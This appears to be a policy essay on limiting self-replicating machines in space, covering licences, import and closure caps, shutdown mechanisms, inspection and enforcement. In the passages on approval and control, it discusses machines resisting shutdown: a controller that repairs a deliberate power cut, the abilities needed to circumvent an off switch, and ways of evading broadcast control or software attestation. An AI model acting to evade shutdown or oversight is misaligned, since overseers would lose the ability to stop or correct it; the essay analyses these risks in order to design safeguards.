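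Independent reviewers would have to test these claims, because the applicant has an incentive to understate the danger. They could run the machines on Earth, give them simulated lunar soil, and try to make them exceed their limits. The United States already has a similar arrangement for nuclear power in space. Under a 2019 presidential memorandum, an independent board reviews the safety analysis for the more hazardous missions. A replicator board would need more time than the 120 to 180 days in the Commerce proposal, since properly testing a machine that copies itself in a year would take at least that long.

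Finally, the owner would need a credible plan for shutting down every copy. If the machines double in number in time *D*, and stopping them takes time *T* from the first sign of trouble, the population grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) before the shutdown. If the licence allowed growth of no more than 10% in that period, *T* could be no longer than about 14% of *D*. Machines that doubled in number every year would have to be stopped within 50 days.

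A launch license could require that operators be able to stop self-replicating machines before their population grows by more than 10%. Machines on the Moon that double every year could meet this test if they obey a radio command. If they ignore it, and someone needs six months to send a spacecraft to disable them, the population grows by 41%. The test would also rule out most interstellar replicators. At four light-years, receiving a report and sending a command back takes eight years, so the machines could double no faster than once every 58 years. A safer design would stop unless it regularly received a signal permitting it to continue, although a copying error could disable that safeguard too.

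### Objections to relying on licences

Strict licensing could drive companies abroad, as the Swarm case suggests. A small country might offer lenient rules to attract launch business, although it would then be a launching state and could be liable for damage. For now, the United States has a strong position because American rockets carry most of the world's cargo to orbit. Like China and New Zealand, it could also require its companies to get approval for payloads they launch from other countries. Under export controls, companies already usually need permission to ship American space hardware to a foreign launch site, but none of these measures would stop a foreign company with a foreign rocket.

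Governments also tend to exempt themselves. The FAA does not decide whether payloads owned or operated by the US government would endanger safety or breach treaties, and the proposed Commerce certificate would exempt missions that the government both owns and operates. These exemptions are a serious weakness because a government might well build the first replicator. NASA studied a self-replicating lunar factory in 1980, long before any company planned one.

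A replicator rule need not include this exemption, however. The 2019 memorandum on nuclear launches covers government missions as well as private ones, and it requires presidential approval for government launches in the most hazardous category. A replicator rule could do the same, but the government would still be judging its own project, so other countries might ask to inspect the payload before launch.

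Licensing also works better for hardware than for software, which the owner can replace long after the inspection. A licence could require fresh approval for each update. If the owner broke this condition, the FCC could revoke its permission to transmit from the United States. But the owner might send the update from a ground station in another country, or by laser, which needs no radio licence.

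## Limits on autonomous manufacturing off Earth

A launch licence covers the machines on a rocket, but a company could ship a 100-tonne factory in ten ordinary-looking loads and assemble it on the Moon. Governments might therefore regulate the factory as well as the rocket. A plant that makes most of its own parts is close to being able to copy itself, and a rule could forbid the copying while still letting the owner make solar panels or propellant.

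According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper on lunar manufacturing, a self-replicating factory needs nearly complete closure in matter, energy and information, meaning it must supply nearly all of its own parts, power and instructions. A rule could keep a factory dependent on Earth for any of these, or limit the number of copies directly.

No government appears to have proposed such a rule. Engineers have suggested generation limits, remote power switches and instructions sent from Earth, but as safety features rather than law. The closure cap and the ban on off-world chip making are illustrations.

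### What a factory could make for itself

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), the report of NASA's 1980 summer study, describes a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton seed and that people on Earth could reprogram by remote control. Freitas and Merkle explain that the study group chose 100 tons partly because NASA could realistically expect to launch that much to the Moon. Nobody had worked out how small a working seed could be.

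The study considered a factory closed only if it had every material, part and assembly technique that its own operations required, so closure was more than a share of mass. The team's method was to look for gaps, add equipment to fill them, and then search again, since the new equipment would need parts too.

Even optimists expected some gaps in what off-Earth systems could make for themselves. According to *Space Studies Institute Lunar Systems Workshop*, an early workshop concluded that a lunar system could make 95% of its own mass in 90 days, but that it made no sense to try to copy the computers and the precision components of the machine tools.

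Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed something much smaller, a probe of about 70 kilograms that would mine asteroids. It would mix metal powder with an organic binder and print parts from the resulting clay. The probe could make its own frames, brackets, antennas and most mechanical parts, which add up to roughly 70% of its mass. It would have to bring the rest from Earth:

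- computers, chips, sensors and radios;
- solar cells;
- lasers and other optical parts;
- power cables, circuitry and the electrical parts of its motors.

A similar probe without the mining and copying equipment would weigh only 25 kilograms, so each copy would save just a few kilograms of launched mass. Borgue and Hein calculate that the design would start to save launch costs after about 17 copies, or after four with 90% closure. In 2020 they thought that someone could build such a probe within ten years, though people on Earth would still handle some of its navigation.

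Laboratory work has addressed only parts of the problem. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) reports that his group had 3D-printed electric motors, which most moving machines need, but not yet any active computing device.

Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, argues that designers underestimate even the metalwork. Digging up rock is easy, but separating out the useful elements on Earth relies on gravity, water or air. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, which are themselves made in furnaces. Nearly all electrical wire has plastic insulation, which depends on an oil industry. Marinko puts the closure assumed in the NASA study at about 90–96% and says the remaining few percent are the hardest parts to make, such as chips, sensors and precision bearings.

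Marinko's essay draws on industrial experience and contains no detailed calculation. Some of the problems he describes are milder on the Moon, which has a sixth of Earth's gravity, and one reader replied that certain asteroids are 3–5% organic material, a possible source of insulation. But Marinko knows of no study that traces every step from raw rock to finished metal parts without supplies from Earth, and he asks his critics to produce one. If he is right, the need to import parts will limit replication for a long time even without a rule, and a rule would begin to matter as engineers learned to make those parts off Earth.

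### Capping closure or imports

A closure cap would forbid an off-world factory from making more than a set share of its own mass. How much this would slow growth depends on the supply of imported parts. Suppose each factory weighs *m* tonnes and has closure *c*, and all the factories together receive *M* tonnes of imported parts a year. The formula that limits copies from a fixed stock of parts then gives the most new factories per year:

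*M* / ((1 − *c*) × *m*)

With 100-tonne factories and 40 tonnes of imports a year, the limits are as follows:

| Closure | Imports per factory (tonnes) | Most new factories per year |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 4 |
| 96% | 4 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 40 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 400 |
| 100% | 0 | No limit from imports |

If imports stay at 40 tonnes a year, owners at 96% closure can add ten factories a year, however many they already have. Over 20 years that makes 200 factories, compared with about a million if the number doubled every year. With imports fixed, growth stays linear until closure is complete.

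A cap at 90% would allow Borgue and Hein's probe and forbid most of the range that Marinko gives for the NASA factory, but it would be easy to evade. A company could import steel frames that its factory was able to make. If these made up 15% of each copy, a factory capable of 99% closure would appear to have 84%, and it could return to 99% as soon as the company stopped buying frames. The cap would have to apply to what the factory can make, which is much harder to measure than what it does make.

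Capping imports would be more practical, because parts from Earth have to travel by rocket, and officials can count them before launch. The quota should limit the number of critical parts as well as their weight. If each factory needed 500 processors, a quota of 5,000 a year would allow ten new factories, no matter how little the processors weighed. Governments would still have to agree on how to divide the quota among countries and companies. A company could also save up its share for several years and use it all at once.

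### Keeping chip making on Earth

A ban on making chips off-world would keep closure below 100%, which would preserve the import limit. It would cost lunar companies little at first, because they would import their chips anyway. Marinko calls a modern chip plant arguably the most complex thing people have ever built.

The ban would have to single out processors and memory, because solar cells are semiconductor devices too. The NASA factory would make its own solar cells, and so would the lunar factories that SpaceX has in mind. A ban on all semiconductor manufacturing would stop one of the most useful lunar industries.

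A replicator might still work without chips. Ellery proposes storing its instructions in magnetic core memory, which the Apollo guidance computer used. Each bit is a tiny magnetised ring with wires running through it, and a factory could make the rings and wires from lunar materials. For control, he proposes printed analogue circuits that work as neural networks. To prevent this, the ban would have to cover any device that computes or stores data, including a simple electronic timer.

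The gap may be tolerable, because such computers would be extremely bulky. Ellery gives the density of 1960s core memory as about a million bits per cubic metre and considers large improvements speculative. At that density, a 100-gigabyte AI model would fill 800,000 cubic metres, the volume of about 320 Olympic swimming pools. A chip ban might therefore prevent a factory from making the hardware for an advanced AI, even if it failed to stop a simple replicator. The ban would then be as useful to people who want to keep advanced AI on Earth as to opponents of self-replicating probes.

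### Approval, power and instructions from Earth

Requiring human approval for each new factory would restrict companies least. Suppose a factory takes 12 months to copy itself and a review adds one month. One factory would then grow to about 600 in ten years, compared with 1,024 without reviews. Officials could avoid this delay by reviewing the next copy while the factory was still building the last one. But an office that can carefully examine ten applications a year could not do the same for 500, so reviews might become a formality once there were enough factories to be dangerous.

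Requiring approval also does little unless someone can stop a factory that copies itself without it. The NASA team proposed a radio signal, on a special channel, that would cut the main power to one factory, a group of factories or all of them. The team thought factories would be comparatively easy to switch off because they get their electricity from a central plant, whereas living cells each generate their own energy. It was less confident about small replicators, of 100 kilograms to 10 tonnes, which might become too numerous for people to control.

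von Tiesenhausen (1982), in *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, worked out the controls in more detail for NASA. In his design a whole field of factories shares one solar power system. A control system for the field ends growth when it reaches the planned production capacity, and it reprograms any factory that contains copying errors. Yet the main job of each factory's own control system is to keep that factory working, and this normally overrides every other requirement. A controller with that priority might deal with a deliberate power cut as it would with a broken cable, by repairing it. The designers would have to write in an exception for shutdown.

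The NASA team saw a similar danger and asked how sophisticated a machine would have to be to find its own off switch and get around it. They concluded that it would need at least four abilities:

1. forming new concepts;
2. inspecting itself;
3. writing its own programs;
4. rebuilding or rewiring its own hardware.

A machine that lacked any of these four probably could not manage it. The team did not know whether having all four would be enough, and called this an urgent subject for research. The list is less reassuring now than in 1980, since AI systems routinely write software and a self-replicating factory is by definition good at building hardware. Freitas and Gilbreath warn that permanently wired rules would not solve the problem, because a machine that understands its own parts well enough to repair them could also rewire them. A machine would find it harder to get around a lack of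 chips than a rule forbidding an action.

Replicating machines can also be built without instructions for copying themselves. In what Freitas and Merkle call a "broadcast architecture", a transmitter sends each building step to all the machines, and copying stops when the transmissions stop. Errors would be less likely to build up over generations, because every copy would follow the same master plan on Earth instead of one inherited from its parent. The NASA group considered a version in which workers on Earth would operate the lunar factory and supply much of the information it needed.

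A machine could defeat this arrangement by recording the instructions as they arrived, so its memory would have to be too small to hold them all. Someone else might transmit a stolen copy of the plans, unless the machine accepted only signals with the right digital signature. Withholding the plans may not stop a very capable machine from reproducing. Freitas and Gilbreath cite work by Richard Laing, who showed that a machine could in principle reproduce by examining its own structure, starting with almost no knowledge of it.

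### Counting generations

Ellery borrows his generation limit from biology. Chromosomes end in protective caps called telomeres, which get shorter each time a cell divides, and most human cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions. His machine would have a tail of blank memory cells attached to its instructions, and it would make copies in rounds:

1. The parent physically removes one cell from its own tail.
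2. A second counter keeps track of how many offspring it makes in that round, normally two.
3. The parent builds blank memory for each offspring, with a tail of the new, shorter length.
4. It copies its instructions into that memory.

Copying ends when the tail runs out. Parents keep reproducing alongside their offspring, so if each machine makes two copies per round, the population triples each round. After 13 rounds there would be 3^13, or about 1.6 million, machines. A larger tail could be used to explore the galaxy.

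Ellery prefers removing a real memory cell to changing a number in software, because a physical change is more robust. The weak point is the second counter. If it fails, a machine could produce offspring without limit, which he compares to cancer. As a backup, he suggests storing a computer virus that would scramble the machine's neural networks if the machine began a third offspring in one round. Simply disconnecting the circuits might not work, because tiny metal whiskers can grow across the gaps.

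If each machine made only one offspring per round, it would not need the second counter. Reaching 1.5 million machines would then take 20 or 21 rounds instead of 13, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for a simpler safeguard. Either way, the failure rate would have to be extremely low. If each of 1.6 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of losing its limit and still being able to reproduce, the chance of this happening to at least one of them would be about 80%.

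The counter protects better against accidents than against a machine whose goal is to keep copying itself. Every parent has to build a memory tail for its offspring, so it already has the tools to build a longer one, and its owners could lengthen the tail just as easily. Ellery still considers such safeguards more realistic than giving up replication, because he thinks the economic benefits are too large for people to forgo. He told Universe Today that he was not convinced runaway replication was a realistic danger, and that part of his aim was to show a fearful public that engineers were working on it.

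### Copies that cannot reproduce

In *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, Barlow (2012) proposes building most machines without the ability to reproduce. His full probe combines robots that explore and mine with a slow assembler that makes the components of a factory. Probes without the assembler can explore a star system and report back, but they eventually run out of fuel and stop.

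In Barlow's plan, full probes, which carry assemblers, would explore roughly the first million star systems. After that, a typical factory would send out only about ten full probes, and probes without assemblers would visit all the other stars in its area. He estimates that this would cut full replications by a factor of about 1,000. Exploring every star with full probes would take some 400 billion replications, so about 400 million would remain. He would also use software to limit the number of probes per factory and the number of generations.

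The scheme would be even better suited to the Moon, where a company might need only one site with the machine tools to build other factories. Its other sites could make panels, propellant or structural beams. Rewriting the software at one of these sites would not enable it to replicate, because it would lack the tools, though someone could deliver them later. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on the site with the machine tools.

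Barlow also wants the probes to remain under direction from Earth. The nearest colonies would send Earth the question "Shall we continue?" every 100 years, and if 1,000 years passed without a positive answer, all copying would end. Since he allows about 1,000 years for a new colony to start sending out probes, this deadline is only about one generation long. A lunar factory that doubled every year would need a deadline of weeks or months. Barlow would also let Earth send software updates, but admits this would make the probes more vulnerable to viruses and mutations.

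### What SpaceX and Tesla have announced

In February 2026, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, claimed that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would be the first von Neumann machine (a machine that replicates itself). The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026) reports the claim. In June, Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, asked whether SpaceX should build a von Neumann probe. Musk replied that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would be the first one.

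These are social media remarks, not engineering plans. To copy themselves from raw materials, robots and solar panels would also need mines, refineries, machine tools and either a chip plant or a supply of chips.

SpaceX's plans for lunar factories are more concrete. On 4 August 2026, during the company's first quarterly earnings call, Musk told investors that SpaceX would land a lot of cargo on the Moon and build factories there with the help of robots, but he gave no details about the robots. According to Wall (2026), in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, the factories are meant to build the company's AI satellites, and Musk mentioned making solar panels and radiators. An electromagnetic launcher would then throw the satellites into space.

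Elon Musk said SpaceX would build satellite factories on the Moon "faster than you think", but Kovac (2026) notes in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that Musk's predictions about timing do not always come true. SpaceX had just reported a quarterly loss of $542 million from its space business and another $1.257 billion from AI. Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac that manufacturing on the Moon was not ludicrous. He pointed to NASA's plan to have a permanent base there by 2032, with a nuclear reactor.

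Only the Starship rocket, which is still in flight tests, and early versions of the robot exist today. Musk has not described a funded programme to build a self-replicating machine. A factory that made only satellites and imported its processors would break none of the limits above, but several would apply if its robots could also build more factories and robots. The time to ask whether they could would be when SpaceX seeks approval for its first lunar factory, before it has spent billions on a design.

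### The cost to lunar industry

Early lunar companies would probably lose little from a ban on self-replication. If a 100-tonne factory could keep producing 95% of its own mass every 90 days, as the Space Studies Institute's workshop expected, it would make about 385 tonnes of goods a year, close to the mass of the International Space Station. One factory might therefore satisfy most customers for years without copying itself.

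A closure cap would cost more than the other limits. To build ten 100-tonne factories, a company with 96% closure has to import 40 tonnes of parts, while a company held to 90% has to import 100 tonnes. Most of the extra 60 tonnes would be parts the factory could have made. Neither a ban on chip making nor a rule requiring approval for each factory would cause this waste.

Limits on autonomous manufacturing would hurt the largest projects most. *NPV cost benefit analysis of self replication* lists several that self-replication might make affordable, including space-based geoengineering to cool the Earth, asteroid deflection and missions to the outer planets. But it also notes that the unfamiliar economics of self-replication would make it hard to attract investors, and legal limits would make it harder still.

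Suppose one of these projects needed 10 million tonnes of equipment. A company that started with one factory and doubled the number every year could make that much in about 15 years. If import limits allowed it only ten new factories a year, it would need roughly 70 years. That delay would be a serious problem if the project were urgent, as geoengineering or asteroid deflection might be, but governments could raise the quota for that project.

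## How compliance could be verified

A ban or licence condition is of little use if nobody can tell whether people comply. Azcárate Ortega, Cesari and Revill (2023), in *Constant Vigilance*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divide verification into three steps: collecting data on a state's activities, analysing the data, and judging whether the state has complied. The judgement is partly political, since governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. Secure World Foundation's *Verifying Compliance Constructs to Constrain Counterspace Capabilities* (2024) finds that several treaties have no verification and that the others use one or more of five methods, including government reports, on-site inspections, and monitoring with a country's own satellites and other sensors.

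Verification does not have to catch every breach. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues write that verification should deter cheating and reveal significant violations before they threaten other states' security. In UNIDIR's *Safeguarding Space Security*, the report of a 2005 conference, Phillip Baines similarly called verification of a ban on space weapons "adequate" if it could detect militarily significant cheating, even if it missed minor breaches.

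This standard is harder to meet for replicators. One hidden weapon in orbit might not matter much to a country with hundreds of satellites, but one working replicator could in time become thousands, so inspectors would have to find it early.

### At the factory

Inspectors would learn most where engineers build and test the machines. They could read the parts list, examine the tools and watch the whole system run. A company that wanted a reliable replicator would probably test it on Earth first, and inspectors who visited regularly would likely notice a test that used tonnes of simulated lunar soil for months.

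Inspectors would be less sure what the machines were for. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues describe "dual-purpose" spacecraft, such as debris removers, that have a harmless function but could also damage other satellites. Inspecting machine tools on the Moon would likewise not reveal whether their owner planned to copy the factory. Inspectors also can't visit a workshop they don't know about.

Inspectors have been stationed at factories before. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans could X-ray missile canisters as they left. This worked because both sides knew the dimensions of the banned missile, but nobody knows what a self-replicating spacecraft would look like.

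### At the launch pad

The Soviet Union produced a detailed plan for inspecting payloads as part of its campaign against weapons in space. It submitted the plan in March 1988 to the Conference on Disarmament, the main international forum for negotiating arms control. The Soviet Union's *Establishment of an International System of Verification of the Non-Deployment of Weapons* (1988) called for an International Space Inspectorate with access to any object that a party intended to launch. It would have worked as follows:

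1. Before each launch, the state would report the time and place, the type of rocket, the orbit and general information about the payload.
2. Inspectors stationed permanently at the launch site would examine the payload before technicians mounted it on the rocket.
3. Inspectors would also visit storage sites, industrial plants, laboratories and test centres that the parties had agreed to open.
4. If a party suspected an undeclared launch, it could demand an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy it, it could ask for an inspection of the launch site and of the area where parts of the rocket had landed.

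The Soviet paper left blanks for the size of the teams and the number of days before a launch that they would start work. The host state would have had its own representatives on each permanent team and a say in who else joined. The paper exempted ballistic missiles that put nothing into orbit.

The inspectorate was never set up. The Conference on Disarmament decides by consensus, and the United States, which was then developing space-based missile defences, did not want a ban on space weapons. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. When Russia and China proposed a treaty against space weapons in 2008, they left verification to a possible later protocol. *Establishing Pre-Launch Inspection Protocols and Regulatory Boundaries for Space Activities* (Raviraja and Vainauskas, 2024) revived the idea with a proposed framework for inspecting rockets and payloads before launch.

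At the 2005 UNIDIR conference, Duan Zhanyuan argued that inspecting launch sites would be more effective than watching satellites, and relatively cheap, because every space object leaves from Earth. He noted a German suggestion that such inspections would make other measures unnecessary. Replication would undermine this argument, because inspectors could intercept the first factory and later shipments of imported parts, but not the copies built in space.

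Inspectors might also be unable to open every payload. A single SpaceX rocket carried 143 satellites in January 2021. Suppose inspectors open a fraction *f* of payloads at random, and a seed factory needs *n* launches, with one load on each. The chance that they open at least one of its loads is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If they open 20% of payloads and the factory needs five launches, this is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Other values give these results:

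| Share of payloads opened | 1 launch | 5 launches | 10 launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

Baines used 90% confidence as an example of a goal for verifying that no one has weapons in space. If five payloads carried weapons, inspectors would have to open about 37% of all payloads to have a 90% chance of opening at least one of the five.

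These figures assume that inspectors would recognise what they saw. That is doubtful, because a furnace, a robot arm and a crate of motors might each look like ordinary equipment for a Moon base. If inspectors grasped the significance of only a quarter of the loads they opened, the 67% would fall to 23%. Inspectors would do better if they kept records of earlier cargo and considered what the items could do together. The calculation also assumes that the owner cannot predict which payloads inspectors will choose, swap the cargo after inspection or launch in secret.

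Random inspections would work badly if one large rocket could carry a whole self-replicating factory, because inspectors who opened 20% of payloads would have only a 20% chance of finding it. They could instead open every very heavy payload and everything bound for the Moon or beyond, which is still a small share of the world's launches. An owner might then claim that cargo would stay in Earth orbit and send it onward later, so someone would have to keep tracking it after launch.

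### Launch notices and registration

States already exchange some information about launches, but very little about payloads. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement from 2002, participating states agree to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. A notice includes the general class of rocket, the launch area, the planned direction and a time window. It doesn't describe the payload, because the code is meant to slow the spread of missiles and build trust between states that have them.

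More than 140 countries have joined the code, which remains in use. It spread widely partly because it requires so little and has no inspectors. China, which launches more rockets than any country except the United States, has still not joined. Canada's *On the Merits of Certain Draft Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures* (2009) explains that states often adopt such measures when they cannot reach the consensus a treaty would need.

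The Registration Convention, a legally binding treaty in force since 1976, requires a launching state to give the UN an object's registration number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's "general function". Most launched objects are on the UN register, but the convention sets no firm deadline and allows vague descriptions. The United States has described secret satellites as spacecraft with practical uses such as weather or communications. A company could register a seed factory as "lunar equipment" without lying. It might not have to register copies the factory made of itself, since nobody launched them.

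Another speaker at the 2005 conference, Nancy Gallagher, advised states seeking more cooperation to start by making their own registrations complete, accurate and timely. All satellite operators would benefit, because better records help prevent collisions. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues list consistent launch notices as a possible sign of compliance, and persistent failure to provide information as a possible sign of non-compliance. They add that no single sign is enough to settle the question. For a replicator ban, notices would mainly help inspectors decide which payloads to open and which spacecraft to follow.

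### In orbit

Once a payload is in orbit, radar and telescopes can track it and often show its size and shape. Canada's foreign ministry commissioned Spar Aerospace's *PAXSAT 'A'* (1985), a study of a satellite that would examine other satellites more closely. A companion design, PAXSAT B, would look down at tanks and other weapons on Earth. The ministry presented the idea in a 1987 brochure, *PAXSAT Concept*.

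Canada wanted to give other countries a way to check treaty compliance for themselves. Dorn (1987), in *PAXSAT*, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union often used secret satellite data to accuse each other of violations, and no third party could check the claims. According to Dorn, the Canadian work concluded that countries other than the superpowers had the necessary technology. Visible-light, infrared and radar sensors could identify a satellite's type "with considerable certainty".

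Canada never built either satellite. PAXSAT A was meant to verify a treaty against space weapons, but governments never agreed on one. Critics had pointed out the lack of a treaty at the time, and Dorn replied that the means of detecting space weapons should advance as fast as the weapons. The 1990 treaty limiting tanks and other forces in Europe, which PAXSAT B might have helped to verify, relied on inspectors on the ground.

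The lack of a treaty was a bigger obstacle to verification than the technology. The US military has used satellites to inspect other satellites in high orbits since 2014, and in 2024 a spacecraft built by the Japanese company Astroscale flew to within about 15 metres of a discarded rocket stage.

A close look at a seed factory in orbit would show its solar panels, its antennas and whether it had joined up with other cargo, but not the tools inside or how many of the factory's own parts they could make. Duan doubted that remote observation could reliably distinguish weapons from other satellites, because so many satellites have both military and civilian uses. Baines was more confident, reasoning that armed forces would have to learn to tell them apart anyway to know what to attack in a war. That would give governments a reason to pay for sensors that can identify weapons, but they have no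 similar reason to pay for ones that can identify replicators unless they come to fear replicators.

### On the Moon and asteroids

Observers can easily lose track of even a famous spacecraft when it is far from Earth. In January 2025 the Minor Planet Center, which keeps the official catalogue of asteroids, announced a new asteroid and withdrew it within a day because the object was the Tesla car that SpaceX had launched towards the orbit of Mars in 2018.

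In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery concludes that evidence of processing on an asteroid would be difficult to recognise. The paper is about alien probes that might have visited long ago, but much of its reasoning also applies to machines that people might build. A self-replicating factory would benefit from recycling its chemicals, using up its by-products and repairing its old machines, so it would leave little waste. The clays and other minerals it produced could resemble natural ones. Many asteroids are loose piles of rubble, which makes signs of mining hard to distinguish from natural damage.

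Early factories built by people on the Moon would probably leave pits and wheel tracks that could be seen from orbit. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, whose camera can show details about half a metre across, has photographed even the footpaths of the Apollo astronauts.

A factory's power supply is the hardest part to hide. Ellery allows 2 megawatts for a 20-tonne factory, which would require a solar array of about 100 by 100 metres. The array would cover about 40,000 pixels in the orbiter's sharpest images. From Earth orbit, the Hubble Space Telescope could barely make it out, because the smallest details it can see on the Moon are about 100 metres across. A buried nuclear reactor would replace the array but would still need radiators on the surface to shed heat.

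Someone also has to notice the factory in the pictures. Ellery describes software that flagged Apollo landing and crash sites as unusual, but notes that an automated method has also flagged parts of Mars as possibly artificial. After the Indian lander Vikram crashed on the Moon in September 2019, NASA did not confirm the location of the debris until December, even though the crash site was roughly known. An engineer in Chennai had found the first piece by comparing pictures from a NASA orbiter.

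Inspectors could look for self-replication by comparing pictures of a site taken at different times with records of what had landed there. This would be stronger evidence than a picture of one factory, which would not prove that it was copying itself. Suppose a site grew from one 100-tonne factory to four while rockets delivered only 15 tonnes. The site must have made about 285 of the 300 new tonnes itself, so its closure (the share of new mass made on site) was about 95%. Inspectors could work this out without going inside, provided they had counted every delivery and knew roughly what the factories weighed.

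The pictures would have to be frequent. If Ellery's population of factories tripled every six months, as he assumes for the Moon, one factory would become nine between yearly photographs. After 13 rounds of copying, the factories would need about 3 terawatts, roughly as much electricity as the whole world uses. Amateur astronomers could see their 15,000 square kilometres of solar arrays, but the discovery would come too late.

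If the factories ran on thorium reactors, the reactors would also change the proportions of certain isotopes in the lunar soil. Detecting this would require very sensitive measurements at the site. The evidence might show years later that a government had lied about a reactor, but it would be useless as an early warning.

Compliance would be much harder to verify on asteroids. In the middle of the main asteroid belt, where sunlight is about an eighth as strong as at Earth, a 2-megawatt solar array would have to be nearly eight times as large as one near Earth. It would cover only a tenth of the visible face of an asteroid one kilometre wide. Even at its closest to Earth, the asteroid would appear to Hubble as a single point of light. The array might change the asteroid's brightness by a few percent, but many asteroids vary more than that as they rotate.

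A reactor would be somewhat easier to find, because its hot radiators would stand out against a cold asteroid at short infrared wavelengths. A sensitive telescope might detect them if astronomers already suspected that asteroid. But more than a million asteroids are known, and no telescope searches them for factories. For now, the practical way to monitor asteroid mining would be to track every spacecraft that leaves for an asteroid.

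### What an AI system will do

Inspectors cannot determine from the hardware what an AI system will do, because its owner can replace the software after launch. Operators routinely send new software to spacecraft, although Mondaq claims that AI in orbit is hard to update. In 2024 NASA engineers rearranged the code on Voyager 1, which launched in 1977 and was 24 billion kilometres away.

Inspectors could still limit how capable the new software might be. Before launch, they could count the chips, record their serial numbers and seal the case. In orbit, the size of the satellite's solar panels would provide an independent check. MIRI's draft agreement allows at most 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Each uses about 700 watts, so 16 would need at least 27 square metres of efficient panels. A satellite with much smaller panels could not run them all at full speed, though larger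 panels might power something else, such as radio transmissions.

Mondaq suggests using remote attestation to check the software. In a typical version, a secure chip computes a short fingerprint of each program as it loads and signs it with a secret key. An inspector on Earth then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. Mondaq also recommends certification before launch and mandatory incident reports. It warns that a control is worthless if its owner can't show how a regulator or court could verify it remotely.

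Attestation can show which program is running but not how it will behave. The same AI model can design a solar panel or a replicator, depending on what its user asks for. The system would also fail if the owner extracted the key before launch or hid another computer on board that never reported. Tampering after launch would be difficult, since nobody could easily reach the chip.

Ongoing telemetry, or measurements sent from the spacecraft, could fill some of the gaps. A lunar factory might transmit its power use, the parts it made and every command it received. The owner could falsify the data, so inspectors would compare it with the factory's heat output and with pictures from orbit. The 1991 START treaty similarly required the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange telemetry recordings from missile flight tests and generally prohibited them from encrypting the signals. A factory,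 however, would have to transmit accurate data for decades, while a missile test lasts less than an hour.

### Military and commercial secrets

Governments would object that inspectors could learn how their spy satellites work, and companies would object that rivals could steal their designs. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* describes a diplomatic paper that lists the predictable objections to monitoring proposals: states oppose on-site inspections, those with good surveillance systems don't want to share the technology or the data, and nobody wants to pay. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues add that only a few countries have the monitoring equipment, so most parties to a treaty would depend on what others chose to tell them.

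Inspectors can sometimes check one fact without seeing everything else. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. Inspectors might similarly be able to count AI chips without learning what programs they ran.

Inspection would work less well for a replicator, because inspectors can't judge whether a set of machines could copy itself without studying the machines in detail, and in doing so they would learn how to build one. A treaty could limit that risk by letting a small, vetted team examine the designs and report only whether the machines broke the rules, but other governments would then have to trust the team.

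Military payloads would be the hardest to inspect. A government might let inspectors X-ray or weigh a spy satellite's container without opening it, to rule out mining machinery. If the treaty exempted military payloads, a government that wanted to launch a seed factory could classify it as military.

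## How a ban could be enforced

How a breach could be stopped depends on when inspectors find it. Before launch, a government can use its own police and courts. For a few hours or days after launch, it may be able to reach the machine with a command or another spacecraft. Once a probe has left the Solar System, enforcers would have to chase it, and if it has started copying itself, they would have to find every copy.

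### Before launch

A government can usually stop its own companies from launching banned technology. It can refuse a licence, seize the payload and prosecute anyone who tries to launch without permission.

Stopping another country's launch is harder. One option is export controls, which limit what foreign builders can buy. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency and the Russian company Glavkosmos over a deal to transfer the technology for a powerful rocket engine. Russia then agreed to sell finished engines without the technology. India developed its own and first flew one successfully in January 2014. The controls probably delayed India's engine by years. A similar delay would help people who want to postpone replicators much more than people who want to ban them forever.

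An embargo could also work after launch if the factory still needed imported parts, and nobody would have to attack it.

Sanctions are less reliable against a determined government. In 2009 the UN Security Council demanded that North Korea stop all launches using ballistic missile technology, including space launches. North Korea still put satellites into orbit in 2012, 2016 and 2023. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The United States, China and Russia are among the countries most likely to be able to build a replicator, and each could veto sanctions against itself.

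### Soon after launch

A rocket reaches orbit in about ten minutes and can send its payload towards the Moon within hours. The owner could order the payload to shut down, and the owner's government could force the owner to do so. If both refused, another country would have to intercept the payload.

The United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites with missiles, but only in low Earth orbit. A factory on its way to the Moon would soon be beyond the range of such missiles. A robotic spacecraft could go farther. In 2022 a Chinese one towed a dead navigation satellite out of its orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. But an interceptor like that would have to be in space already, or ready to launch, and the factory might manoeuvre to avoid it.

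Destroying a factory in Earth orbit would also endanger other satellites. China's 2007 missile test hit a satellite of less than a tonne and produced more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris. Destroying a 100-tonne factory could produce far more. Towing the factory away or jamming its radio would be safer, although jamming would not stop a machine that needed no instructions.

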